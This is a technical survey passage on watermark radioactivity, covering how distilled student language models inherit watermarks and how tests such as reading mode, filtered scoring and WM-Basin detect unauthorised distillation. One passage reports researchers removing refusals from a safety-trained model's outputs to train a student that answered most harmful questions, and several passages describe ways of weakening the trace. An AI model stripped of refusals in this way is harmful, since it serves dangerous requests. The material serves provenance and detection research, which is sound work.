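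The very small Gumbel-max p-values at *k* = 2 should be read with some caution. On average, 34% of the three-token sequences in the text-trained student's passages were repeats, compared with 3% for the original Llama 2, evidently because the student learned its teacher's repetitiveness along with the watermark. At *k* = 2, each repeat is the same two-token window followed by the same token, so the test counts the same evidence more than once. The student trained on probabilities repeated only 11%, so its p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹² is less inflated.

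Conversely, the large p-values can make a learned watermark look absent. The median of 0.3 for Gumbel-max at *k* = 4 comes from passages of only 200 tokens. If 100 such passages each supplied new evidence, their combined p-value would be roughly one in ten million. In their *TextSeal* experiments, Sander and colleagues scored over a million predictions per distilled student and found distortion-free watermarks with three-token windows.

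### More text, more keys and more training

Gu and colleagues varied the amount of training from about 5 million to 164 million tokens, and the watermark grew steadily stronger without levelling off. For the green list with a window of *k* = 2 tokens, training on probabilities for five times as long, and on more data, cut the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. Longer windows therefore seem to slow learning rather than prevent it.

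A detail of the watermarking software supports the idea that students learn each window separately. For *k* = 2, the software added the two tokens' ID numbers before hashing, so the billion possible windows had only 63,999 different sums, and windows with the same sum shared a green list. A student that learned this pattern would have had about 2,560 examples per list, half as many as at *k* = 1, and should have learned the watermark fairly well. But the p-value for the text-trained student rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ at *k* = 1 to 0.1 at *k* = 2. The student probably couldn't use the shared sums because token IDs are arbitrary labels that the model never handles as numbers.

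The team also watermarked half of the training passages with one key and half with another. With Gumbel-max at *k* = 2, the median p-value rose from 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.003 for one key and 0.004 for the other. This fits the synonym example. Two keys favour the same word, "big" or "large", half the time. When they disagree, each word appears equally often, so each key's favourite appears 75% of the time on average instead of 100%. With more keys, the average would move closer to 50%. A provider could use many keys to make its watermark harder to learn, but it would have to test for every key and correct the p-value for the extra tests.

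The mark also survived random edits to about 20–30% of the tokens in the student's passages. It was stronger at lower temperatures. For the student trained on green-list probabilities with *k* = 1 and δ = 2, the median p-value fell from 7 × 10⁻⁹ at temperature 1 to 10⁻¹² when the software always chose the most probable token. An inherited watermark is a bias in the student's own probabilities, and lowering the temperature amplifies that bias. A normal watermark relies on the random draw, so it has less influence on which tokens are chosen at low temperatures.

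Further training damaged the watermark much more. Three students that had learned from probabilities lost it within 2,500 steps of training on ordinary web text. That is about 41 million tokens, only a quarter of the amount they had learned the watermark from. The mechanism that teaches a watermark also explains the loss, since ordinary text pulls the student's probabilities back towards ordinary frequencies. The experiment did not include students trained on watermarked text. It also tested only short passages for the watermark, so a fainter trace may have remained.

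### A tool for open models and its side effect

The team wanted to help developers who release their models' weights. Separate software adds a conventional watermark, and anyone who runs an open model themselves can leave that software out. A model that had learned the watermark would write marked text without it. But the model can lose the watermark under further training, which is a serious obstacle because people often fine-tune open models. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) later pursued the same goal by changing the weights directly instead of training a student.

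The experiments with sampled text also showed that a student can learn a watermark without the cooperation of the teacher's owner. Training on enough watermarked output can be sufficient, even if the student differs from the teacher in family and size. Gu and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B, which has a different vocabulary from Llama 2, on Llama 2's watermarked text. It learned the *k* = 1, δ = 2 green list with a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶. However, these students trained only on watermarked text. In an ordinary distillation, watermarked text may be a small part of the mixture, and Sander and colleagues studied that case.

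Gu and colleagues saw the inherited watermark mainly as a risk to the teacher's owner. They collected 52,000 answers from a watermarked Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They then removed the refusals and trained Alpaca-7B on the rest. The trained model gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions, while Llama 2-Chat gave none. The harmful answers had a median watermark p-value of 0.002, so someone might blame Llama 2-Chat for them. The team concluded that people can use a watermark to show that a model wrote a text but should not use it to blame a particular model.

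### Would an undetectable watermark leave anything to learn?

If students learn watermarks from repeated skews, they might be unable to learn a watermark that has none. The scheme of Christ and colleagues comes close to having none. They call a watermark *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts of the algorithm's choice. The algorithm's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the key's length.

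Their scheme begins each response with ordinary random sampling and adds up −log₂ p for the chosen tokens, where p is each token's probability. This total measures the randomness in the text so far. Once it reaches a threshold, that opening text becomes part of the seed, and each later position gets a random-looking number determined by the key, the opening and the position. The detector is not given the opening's length, so it tries every possible length and checks whether the remaining text scores unusually high.

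An opening with that much randomness almost never occurs twice, so each response gets its own seeds, much as if it had its own key. After "lived in a", the watermark favours "big" in one response and "large" in another, and across a large training set it favours each about equally often. This also makes the mark fragile, since a change to the opening ruins every seed after it.

Undetectability strictly limits what someone without the key can learn from a student. Training is an efficient algorithm, so if students of the marked model behaved recognisably differently from students of the original, an observer could expose the watermark by training a student and examining it. The definition of undetectability rules this out.

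But someone testing for an inherited watermark has the key, and the definition does not cover that case. For example, a student might memorise a long watermarked passage and reproduce it word for word. The detector would then find the watermark, even if no one without the key could.

Whether a student could write *new* text that carries the mark depends on a separate property, *unforgeability*. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a scheme as unforgeable if no efficient attacker who has seen marked texts can produce a text that is far from all of them and still passes the detector. Their scheme achieves this by hiding a digital signature of each block of text in the next block. Only a few undetectable schemes are also unforgeable.

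A developer who trains a student and samples from it is in effect such an attacker, even if unintentionally. So under an unforgeable watermark, the detector can flag the student's text only if it closely resembles text the teacher wrote. Lin and colleagues argue that a positive result would then be strong evidence of distillation. Positive results would also be rare, because the detector would miss a student that learned from the teacher without copying its text.

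Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, more directly link how hard a watermark is to detect with how hard it is to learn. They show that several common schemes, including green lists and Gumbel-max, are detectable over many queries. One explanation they suggest is that simple machines can generate the watermarked patterns, and algorithms can learn such machines from a manageable number of examples. They also outline an undetectable scheme based on a more complex kind of machine, which is hard to learn if a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe.

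These results concern whether an algorithm can learn the whole hidden pattern, but a test for inheritance needs only a slight bias that adds up over millions of tokens. A pattern that is learnable in theory may also be learned only weakly in practice, as it was by the students at *k* = 4.

A student model probably inherits no trace of the watermark of Christ and colleagues beyond the text it copies. To mark a new response, the student would have to predict the random-looking numbers for an opening it had never encountered, and the cryptography is designed to make that infeasible without the key. No comparable argument covers every undetectable watermark. None of these four theoretical papers reports training a student on undetectably marked text and testing it with the key, so whether students can inherit such watermarks remains an open question.

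## Testing whether a model was trained on watermarked text

A developer who distils someone else's model may mix its answers with other data, and has no reason to help a tester. Sander and colleagues designed tests for this situation in their 2024 paper on radioactivity. The tests can detect watermarked text when it makes up only 1% of a student model's fine-tuning data, but their power depends heavily on what the tester knows about the training data and how closely the tester can examine the student.

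### Two definitions and four settings

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity relative to a particular statistical test. A dataset is α-radioactive if the test can reject, with a p-value below α, a null hypothesis that covers every case in which the student did not train on that dataset. The definition for a teacher model is the same, with the teacher's outputs in place of the dataset. A smaller α means a stronger trace.

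Rejecting the null hypothesis rules out innocence only if the hypothesis covers every innocent case. Training on any text marked with the tested key could cause a positive result, so the result does not identify a particular dataset. A watermark test therefore fits the definition for models better than the one for datasets.

A tester can have open or closed access to the student. With *open* access, they can feed any text into the student and read its scores for the next token, as anyone can if the developer has released the weights. With *closed* access, they see only the text the student returns, as with most commercial chatbots.

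The test can also be supervised or unsupervised. In a *supervised* test, the tester has the text that the student may have learned from. This is possible if the developer got the teacher's answers through an identifiable account and the teacher's owner kept copies. In an *unsupervised* test, the tester doesn't know which of the teacher's outputs the developer used, perhaps because the developer used other people's accounts. Sander and colleagues consider this the most realistic case.

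The *degree of supervision*, *d*, describes the cases in between. It is the share of the retained text that the student trained on. If the owner kept 50,000 answers and the student trained on 5,000 of them, *d* is 10%.

### Why the ordinary detector is weak

The obvious test is to run the ordinary watermark detector on the student's answers to many questions. In the slides for their conference talk, Sander and colleagues note that this test rarely gives a p-value below 0.1 when the marked share of the training text is low. The student can favour green tokens only after windows that it learned from marked text. Tokens elsewhere in its answers are green only by chance, so they add noise to the score but no signal.

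Detecting such a weak signal takes roughly a million tokens, but Fernandez reports that the ordinary detector's theoretical p-values become unreliable at around that length. With much less text, the detector misses students that learned from the teacher, and with that much it can flag students that did not. The improved tests therefore have to concentrate the signal and keep the p-values valid.

### Reading mode

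With open access, the tester can choose which windows the student sees. In what Sander and colleagues call *reading mode*, the student does not write any text of its own. Instead, the software

1. feeds a watermarked text by the teacher into the student,
2. records the token that the student predicts at each position,
3. rebuilds the green list for that position from the key and the preceding tokens of the teacher's text, and
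4. counts how many of the student's predictions are green.

Suppose the teacher's text is "The weather today was cold and overcast". After "cold and", the software checks whether the student's prediction is green. It ignores the teacher's own word, "overcast", because the watermark made that word likely to be green regardless of what the student had learned. In their later *TextSeal* paper, Sander and colleagues use the same procedure and specify that the prediction is the student's most probable token.

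In a supervised test, the owner runs the student on the text that the owner kept. In an unsupervised test, the owner uses the teacher to generate new watermarked text of the kind the developer probably used, such as English dialogues. The student was not trained on these new texts, but they share many short windows with its training text.

Reading mode is also efficient, because one pass through a text gives a prediction at every position. In the main experiment, about 2,000 passes over 256-token texts produced 500,000 predictions, and removing repeats left 225,000. With that many predictions, a green share of about 25.4%, instead of the 25% expected by chance, gives a p-value of 10⁻⁵, and about 26.0% gives 10⁻³⁰.

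### Filtering the student's answers

With closed access, the tester has to score text that the student writes. To exclude most of the irrelevant windows, Sander and colleagues score a token only if the window before it is on a list of windows that probably appeared in the student's watermarked training data. For a supervised test, the list contains every window in the retained text. For an unsupervised test, it contains the windows in new watermarked text from the teacher. A supervised tester can also prompt the student with questions from the retained text, since it may reproduce the answers it learned.

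A hypothetical example shows why discarding data can help. Suppose a student writes 100,000 tokens, and 10,000 of them follow windows it has learned. Of those 10,000 tokens, 30% are green, compared with 25% of the rest, so the student produces about 500 more green tokens than expected by chance. If the tester scores all 100,000 tokens, this excess is only 3.7 standard deviations. If a perfect filter keeps just the 10,000 relevant tokens, the same excess is 11.5 standard deviations.

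Real filters help less than this. In a supervised test of a student whose training text was 1% marked, filtering lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 scored tokens. Sander and colleagues also compared filters on a student whose training text was 10% marked, using unwatermarked prompts and 1.5 million tokens of the student's output. The typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴·⁷ without a filter, 10⁻⁵·² with the unsupervised filter and 10⁻⁵·⁵ with the supervised one. The filters helped more in the least successful of the ten runs, where the unsupervised filter lowered the p-value from 0.013 to 0.004 and the supervised one lowered it to 0.0002.

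Most of the power in the unsupervised test therefore came from the amount of text. Sander and colleagues expect filters to help more with longer windows, where an even smaller share of the possible windows carries any signal.

### Why the tests skip repeated tokens

As in ordinary detection, the software scores each combination of window and next token only once. But this is not enough when the tester shows the student watermarked text, because the student may copy the watermark from that text.

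Sander and colleagues give the example of a teacher's text that reads "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." Suppose "nice" is green after "weather is". When the student reaches the second "weather is", it will probably predict "nice" because "nice" followed the first one. That prediction is green even if the student never trained on watermarked text. In reading mode, the software therefore skips every position whose window has already appeared in the text.

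With closed access, the software skips windows that appeared in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that wasn't trained on watermarked text could test positive by repeating watermarked text from the prompt. In the extreme case, a model asked to repeat a watermarked sentence returns a watermarked answer.

These additional rules have a large effect. The table shows average p-values for a student whose fine-tuning text contained no watermark, after the software scored about a million tokens. A valid test should give an average of 0.5. Fernandez explains that the right-hand column already counts each combination of window and next token only once, so the failures there come from copying.

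| Access | Average p-value with the rules against copying | Average p-value without them |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

A little copying can produce such a false alarm. Suppose a student model that wasn't trained on watermarked text copies 2% of a million scored tokens from its prompts, and half of the copied tokens are green instead of a quarter. That adds 5,000 green tokens to the expected count, or 11.5 standard deviations, which gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

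Together, these rules give the p-value a mathematical justification. If a student model wasn't trained on watermarked text, its output is independent of the key, so each distinct combination it produces has the same chance γ of being green. If the hash function also behaves ideally, the number of green tokens follows a binomial distribution. The rules discard some real evidence, but Sander and colleagues preferred a less powerful test with sound p-values.

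The p-values were also checked by experiment. For open access, the innocent student was tested with eight watermarks, using three sets of more than 1.5 million tokens for each. The average p-value was slightly below 0.5, perhaps because sequences shorter than the scored combinations still repeat. Training many innocent students would have been expensive, so these checks varied the texts and watermark settings but used the same student. A few dozen tests of one student are too few to measure how often false alarms with p below 10⁻⁵ occur, so for p-values that small the tester has to rely on the mathematical argument.

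Other watermarks for catching imitators have a less sound basis. Some replace words with chosen synonyms, and their tests assume that natural text uses each synonym at a fixed rate. When Sander and colleagues ran the official code for one such test on unmarked answers, the p-value was 0.76 for ten lines of text but 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000 lines. The error in the assumption was too small to matter in the short passage, but with more text it led the test to wrongly detect a watermark with near certainty.

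### The main experiment

The teacher was Llama-2-chat-7B, an open chat model from Meta. Sander and colleagues gave it a general instruction and three examples, and had it write 20 pairs of instructions and answers at a time. After removing unfinished answers and near-duplicates, they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They made one collection with a watermark and one without. The watermark used a green list with γ = 0.25, δ = 3 and a window of *k* = 2 tokens. The ordinary detector could typically find it in about 100 tokens with a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

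They then fine-tuned the older Llama-1-7B on six mixtures of the two collections, in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the text was watermarked. They trained each student on its mixture for about three passes. They chose Llama-1 because its original training data differed from the teacher's, so similarities between the two models were less likely to come from shared training data.

The watermark had little effect on the students' measured abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the student trained on no watermarked text scored 33.6%, the student trained on half watermarked text scored 35.0%, and the student trained only on watermarked text scored 31.0%. The average over four other benchmarks stayed between 15.5% and 15.9% for the evaluated students. A developer would be unlikely to notice the watermark from these scores.

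The table gives the main results. For scale, 1% of the training text is about 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

| Access | Supervised test | Unsupervised test |
|---|---|---|
| Open | p below 10⁻³⁰ at 1% marked text | p below 10⁻⁵ at 5%, below 10⁻¹⁰ at 10% |
| Closed | p below 10⁻¹⁰ at 1% marked text | p below 10⁻⁵ at about 10% |

When none of the training text was marked, all the tests gave unremarkable p-values.

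A tester who holds the training text can detect a very small marked share even with closed access. Without that text, open access gives much stronger evidence than closed access. At a marked share of 10%, the unsupervised test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹² after 250,000 tokens with open access, but only about 10⁻³ with closed access. For the main closed-access results, the team scored 600,000 of the 1.5 million tokens the student wrote, which took around 10,000 queries. This took about five hours on one graphics processor on the team's own hardware, but a company that sells access to its model might limit or block so many queries.

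Each of these p-values was calculated by averaging the exponents from several runs, so runs with p-values of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ would count as 10⁻⁵. The average describes the typical strength of the signal but is not a strict p-value, and some runs were much weaker, as the comparison of filters shows. The runs used different test texts rather than different students trained under the same conditions, so they do not show how much the trace varies between students.

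The share of marked text needed for detection depends on the watermark and the training method, and Sander and colleagues do not claim that 5% is always enough. Later results suggest that the closed-access test can do much worse. Chang and colleagues tried it on student models each trained on only 1,900 reasoning traces. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 29% of them with a one-token window and 1.3% with a three-token window.

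### How the watermark changes the trace

To compare window lengths, Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-7B continue the openings of English Wikipedia articles and trained Llama-1-7B entirely on the watermarked continuations. They scored 30,000 tokens of each student's output, with closed access. The table gives the average exponent of the p-value, so −10 means 10⁻¹⁰. The rows for the training text give the ordinary detector's results on 100 tokens of that text.

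| Watermark and tested text | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, training text | −8.6 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Green list, student's text | −43.7 | −10.2 | −1.4 |
| Gumbel-max, training text | −7.7 | −7.6 | −7.1 |
| Gumbel-max, student's text | −47.2 | −18.4 | −2.8 |

A longer window weakened the student's trace but hardly affected detection in the teacher's text, as Gu and colleagues also found. At *k* = 4, the green-list student's typical p-value was about 0.04, even though all of its fine-tuning text was watermarked. A provider that chooses a long window to protect its watermark from theft therefore makes unauthorised distillation harder to detect.

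Gumbel-max left at least as strong a trace as the green list at every window length, although it is distortion-free.

The team also tested a *multi-bit* watermark, which hides a short message in the text instead of only marking it. In a supervised test with closed access, they recovered parts of the message from the student's answers. Recovery improved as the watermarked share of the training text grew. They tried messages of 8, 16 and 32 bits, and longer ones were harder to recover. A provider might use such a message to identify which version of the teacher, or which customer, the training text came from.

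Sander and colleagues expect other watermarks that hash a window of preceding tokens to be radioactive too. They did not test the position-based scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, because its detector has to estimate p-values by simulation. They calculated that estimating p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ this way would take about 10¹⁶ times as many operations as their own tests. Gu and colleagues had already found that student models can learn this watermark, so the obstacle is the computation needed to obtain strong evidence.

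### How training changes the trace

In another set of experiments, the team used the instruction data again, watermarked all of it, and varied how the student trained on it. They used reading mode on new watermarked text and scored only 10,000 predictions.

| What the team varied | Average exponent of the p-value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ | −32.4, −49.6 and −58.0 |
| One, two, three and four passes through the data | −20.8, −29.2, −33.2 and −34.8 |
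| Full fine-tuning and Q-LoRA | −32.4 and −11.0 |
| Student with 7 and 13 billion parameters | −32.4 and −33.2 |
| Teacher with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters | −32.4, −31.1 and −31.7 |

The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the weights. A higher rate or more passes through the data make the student fit its training text more closely, including the watermark. Q-LoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the original weights in compressed form, left a much weaker trace than full fine-tuning. For a faint bias, the exponent grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens scored, so a tester would need about three times as many tokens to be as confident about the Q-LoRA student as about the fully fine-tuned one. The sizes of the teacher and student had little effect on the strength of the trace.

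The unmarked part of the training data had a larger effect. With 10% marked text, the average exponent was −15 when the same teacher generated the rest without a watermark and −32 when people wrote it. Sander and colleagues suggest that human text shares fewer short token sequences with the marked text. Unmarked text from the same teacher contains many of the same sequences, followed by ordinary word choices, which would partly cancel the bias. If this is right, the main experiment was a hard case for the tests, because all of its unmarked data came from the teacher.

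### Testing in the wrong language

An unsupervised tester might not know the language of the developer's training text. To see how much this matters, Sander and colleagues prompted a student model trained on watermarked English text with Wikipedia openings in five languages. They scored 250,000 tokens per language with closed access.

| Language of the prompts | Average exponent of the p-value |
|---|---|
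| English | below −50 |
| French | −7.8 |
| Spanish | −5.7 |
| German | −4.0 |
| Catalan | −2.1 |

The trace was much weaker outside English, presumably because the other languages share fewer windows with the training text. But a tester can run the test in several languages and combine the p-values with *Fisher's method*, which adds up −2 ln p over the tests and compares the total with the distribution it would have if the student had not been trained on watermarked text and the tests were independent. The combined p-value for the five languages was below 10⁻⁵⁰. For the four languages other than English, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

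The same approach could help a tester who does not know whether the student learned from dialogues, essays or mathematics problems. The combined result would show that the student had learned the watermark, but not from which kind of text.

### Removing the trace

A developer who suspects a watermark can try to remove it by fine-tuning the model again on unmarked text. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then on OASST1, a set of human-written conversations. The average exponent of the test's p-value went from −15 to −8. By this measure, the second round removed about half of the evidence, and a tester could roughly compensate by scoring twice as many tokens.

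Gu and colleagues' student models appeared to lose their watermark completely after further training, but the tests used only short passages, in which a faint trace can go undetected.

Sander and colleagues also mention that a developer could paraphrase the marked text before training, or use a training method that limits how much the student learns from any one example. They did not test these defences but expect them to weaken the trace, so the tester would need more data.

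### Membership inference on unmarked text

If the teacher's owner did not use a watermark, they could try *membership inference*, which tests whether a model was trained on particular text. A student usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so its loss on that text is lower. Sander and colleagues built such a test for comparison.

They measured the student's loss on passages of up to 256 tokens and adjusted it for how easily a standard program could compress each passage, because simple text has a low loss even if the student never trained on it. They then compared the losses on 5,000 of the teacher's answers that the student had not trained on with those on a second set, which mixed 5,000 answers it had trained on with varying numbers it had not. A *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of losses and gives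 a p-value for a gap that large.

The next table compares this with the watermark test in reading mode, for students that got 5% of their training data from the teacher. The figures are again average exponents.

| Share of retained text the student used (*d*) | Membership inference | Watermark test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.4 | −5.8 |
| 1% | −0.6 | −6.5 |
| 5% | below −30 | −16.0 |
| 10% | below −30 | below −30 |

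Membership inference was the stronger test at *d* = 5%, and it did not need a watermark. But when the student had used only 1% of the retained text, or 5,000 of 500,000 answers, membership inference failed to detect the training. In a fully unsupervised test, the tester has none of the answers the student trained on, so the p-value from membership inference is random. The watermark test still works because it measures preferences for certain tokens after short windows of tokens, and these windows also occur in text the student has never seen.

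The comparison also made membership inference easier, since both sets of answers came from the same model and procedure. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that most research on membership inference uses such controlled conditions. To prove that a model trained on certain data, a tester has to reject the null hypothesis at a low false positive rate, which requires knowing how the model would behave if it had not trained on them. In a real dispute, the developer would have chosen the prompts. The owner could have the teacher write new answers for comparison, but if these covered different subjects, the student's loss might differ for reasons unrelated to training.

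The method Sander and colleagues used also needs open access, because the tester has to read the student's probabilities. Newer methods relax this requirement. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes PETAL, which needs only generated text and estimates tokens' probabilities from their similarity in meaning. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a student has little left to learn from text it has already trained on. The method estimates how much the student could still learn by adding carefully chosen material to the prompt, which imitates further training without changing the weights. A variant also works from generated text alone. These methods allow membership inference with closed access, but the tester still needs the suspected training text, because they test particular samples.

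## Watermark traces in distilled reasoning models

The student models in the 2024 experiments learned from short texts, and most of the watermarked texts used a green list with a two-token window. Companies that distil a rival's model today often want its *reasoning traces*, the long step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. These traces have low entropy, so a watermark has few token choices to influence. In 2026, two studies from Meta tested whether students still inherit distortion-free watermarks from such traces.

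### Distilling a maths student

Sander and colleagues ran one of these experiments for their *TextSeal* paper. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and the student was the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The teacher answered 5,000 maths problems that the student could not solve, separately using Gumbel-max, TextSeal (α = 0.1), SynthID-Text (10 rounds) and no watermark. All three watermarks used a window of *k* = 3 tokens.

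The team kept a trace only if it finished its reasoning, gave a correct final answer and did not contain the same 100-character passage three times. Fewer than half of the traces passed. Gumbel-max lost the most traces because its fixed choices often made the teacher loop. Its surviving traces were also shorter, averaging about 2,400 tokens, compared with 3,300 to 3,500 for the others.

Each student trained with LoRA for three passes over its traces. The team then scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions per student in reading mode on the same traces. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The last two columns come from repeat experiments in which every student had either the same number of traces (1,991) or the same amount of text (about 15.1 million characters).

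| Watermark | Traces kept | p-value for the student | Accuracy | Accuracy, equal traces | Accuracy, equal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |

All three watermarks passed to the student models. TextSeal left the strongest trace, partly because its student had more training data and partly because its scoring is weighted by entropy. When the students had equal amounts of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace.

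The *TextSeal* paper also reports far smaller p-values for the TextSeal student in a comparison of eight ways to weight the tokens. The best weighting gave 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, and equal weights gave 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴. Both disagree with the 2 × 10⁻³⁶ in the results table, although the paper describes the same test. Any of these values would rule out chance, but the exact exponent is not very reliable.

The watermarks did not make the traces less useful. Before training, the student solved 64.5% of the GSM8K problems, and every version of the training raised this by at least ten points. The differences in accuracy between watermarks are probably noise, because the Gumbel-max student's accuracy varied by about a point across the three experiments even though it used the same 1,991 traces in each.

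This was a supervised test with open access, the easiest case for a tester. A company that suspects a rival's commercial chatbot usually has neither advantage.

### The watermark as a direction in the weights

Chang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the TextSeal team, designed a test for that harder case in *Watermark Basins*. The idea came from comparing the weights of two student models. Both start from the same model and learn from the same teacher's answers to the same problems, but only one of them gets watermarked answers.

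Let *c* be the list of weight changes in the student that trained on clean traces, and *m* the list for the student that trained on marked ones. Chang and colleagues call *c* the *task direction*, because it reflects learning to do maths like the teacher. They then remove from *m* everything that points the same way as *c*:

*w* = *m* − (*m*·*c* / *c*·*c*) *c*.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and clean training changes them by *c* = (4, 0) while marked training changes them by *m* = (5, 1). Then *m*·*c* is 20 and *c*·*c* is 16, so the formula subtracts 1.25 × (4, 0) from *m* and leaves (0, 1), which is called the *watermark direction*.

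Chang and colleagues moved the marked student's weights by various amounts along the watermark direction and the task direction, and ran the 2024 open-access test at each point. A small step in the watermark direction destroyed the signal, but it survived much larger steps in the task direction. They call the region where the signal survives a *watermark basin* and describe it as a long, narrow valley. Later training that mostly changes how a model does its tasks should move the model along the valley and leave the watermark in place.

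This map covers one student and one key. The remainder *w* may also contain more than the watermark, since two sets of traces differ in wording even if neither is watermarked. The geometry therefore motivates the test but does not prove that it works.

### Comparing gradients instead of counting tokens

The resulting test, WM-Basin, works without access to the suspect model's weights. It uses a *probe*, a small clean model that the tester owns, to turn text into something like a direction in weight space. The test has three stages.

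1. **Gradients.** For any text, the probe's *gradient* is the list of small weight changes that would do most to make the text more probable. It is a preview of what training on the text would do. The tester averages the gradients of the suspect's answers to about 1,900 maths problems, using the first 512 tokens of each. The tester also has the teacher answer 512 other problems under the real key and again under each of 999 *decoy* keys, which nobody has ever used to mark the teacher's public output. This gives one average gradient per key.
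2. **Removing what all models share.** Any maths answer pushes the probe towards writing maths, so all these gradients look alike. The tester collects answers from 43 clean public models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and deletes those directions from every gradient.
3. **Ranking.** The tester measures how closely the suspect's remaining gradient points in the same direction as each key's, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

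If *b* decoys match the suspect at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is (1 + *b*)/1,000. With six such decoys it is 0.007, and with none it is 0.001, the lowest possible value.

WM-Basin likely has an advantage over the 2024 test because its gradients retain how often the suspect model uses a phrase. The older test has to skip repeats, so it runs out of new evidence as the text gets longer. In one experiment, its detection rate peaked within half a million tokens and then fell, while WM-Basin's kept rising up to 10 million.

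The probe and the suspect model can come from different families. With *k* = 3 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, Qwen probes detected 69–89% of a group of Qwen students and Llama probes detected 67–72%. However, the probe first needs brief training on unmarked traces from the teacher. Without this training, the best alternative detected only 33%.

### Why the rank is a valid p-value

If the suspect model never learned from text marked with the real key, that key is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, because the provider drew it from the same random generator as the decoys and the software treats all 1,000 keys identically. It would rank first one time in 1,000 and in the top ten one time in 100. This is true however the scores are distributed. It also holds if the suspect writes like the teacher for an innocent reason, because that resemblance raises the scores of all the keys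 alike.

The guarantee is an average over keys, but a provider may use one key for years. Chang and colleagues treated each of the 1,000 keys in turn as the real one and tested the 43 clean models at three temperatures. With the cut-off at 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of these 129 cases. One key in ten flagged 9.9% or more, and the worst flagged 23–26%, depending on the window. If the keys were interchangeable, chance alone would rarely push the worst above 13.5%. A provider would therefore benefit from testing its key on clean models before adopting it, although 129 cases are too few to confirm a false positive rate of 0.1% for any single key.

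Stronger evidence also takes much more computation here than in a token-counting test. Each key takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor, so the bank of 1,000 keys took around 450 hours, though the tester can reuse it for every suspect. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ would require 99,999 decoys and about 45,000 hours. The 2024 test can reach such values by scoring more predictions from one student.

### Detection rates over 24 architectures

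In the main experiment, Chang and colleagues distilled one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into 24 kinds of student, ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. They trained up to 50 students of each kind, or about 1,200 per window length, each on 1,900 TextSeal-marked traces. They ran WM-Basin and the 2024 closed-access test on the same text from each student.

| Window length | WM-Basin, 1% false positives | 2024 test, 1% | WM-Basin, 0.1% false positives | 2024 test, 0.1% |
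|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 86% | 52% | 79% | 29% |
| *k* = 2 | 78% | 29% | 66% | 12% |
| *k* = 3 | 65% | 7% | 45% | 1.3% |

WM-Basin is clearly the better test here, but the comparison somewhat understates how well token counting can work. When the 2024 test gave more weight to high-entropy tokens, its detection rate for one group of student models, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, rose from 28% to 60% at *k* = 1 and from 6% to 40% at *k* = 2. At *k* = 3 it stayed at 2%, compared with 84% for WM-Basin.

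Chang and colleagues conclude that WM-Basin mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, and that a developer could therefore evade it only by giving up the ability they wanted. The smallest students fit this account, since those with 135 million parameters solved under 2% of the GSM8K problems and WM-Basin rarely detected them. But Qwen3-8B-Base students solved 87% at *k* = 3, and WM-Basin detected only 24% of them at 0.1% false positives. At *k* = 1, the 2024 test detected 88% of Gemma-2-2B students and WM-Basin only 7%, so the two tests do not simply detect the same trace with different sensitivity.

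### Temperature, teacher and watermark

Chang and colleagues varied the conditions, using Qwen2.5-3B as the student. The table shows detection rates at *k* = 3 and a 1% false positive rate.

| What the team varied | WM-Basin | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's temperature: 1.0 | 99% | 9% |
| Teacher's temperature: 0.7 | 93% | 2% |
| Teacher's temperature: 0.5 | 51% | 2% |
| Teacher: gpt-oss-120B | 76% | 10% |
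| Teacher: QwQ-32B | 97% | 74% |
| Teacher: Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 87% |
| Watermark: Gumbel-max | 100% | 10% |
| Watermark: SynthID-Text | 96% | 8% |
| Watermark: green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 2) | 68% | 2% |

A developer who can lower the teacher's temperature can easily weaken the evidence, because the traces then carry less of the watermark. At *k* = 1, however, WM-Basin still detected every student at a temperature of 0.5.

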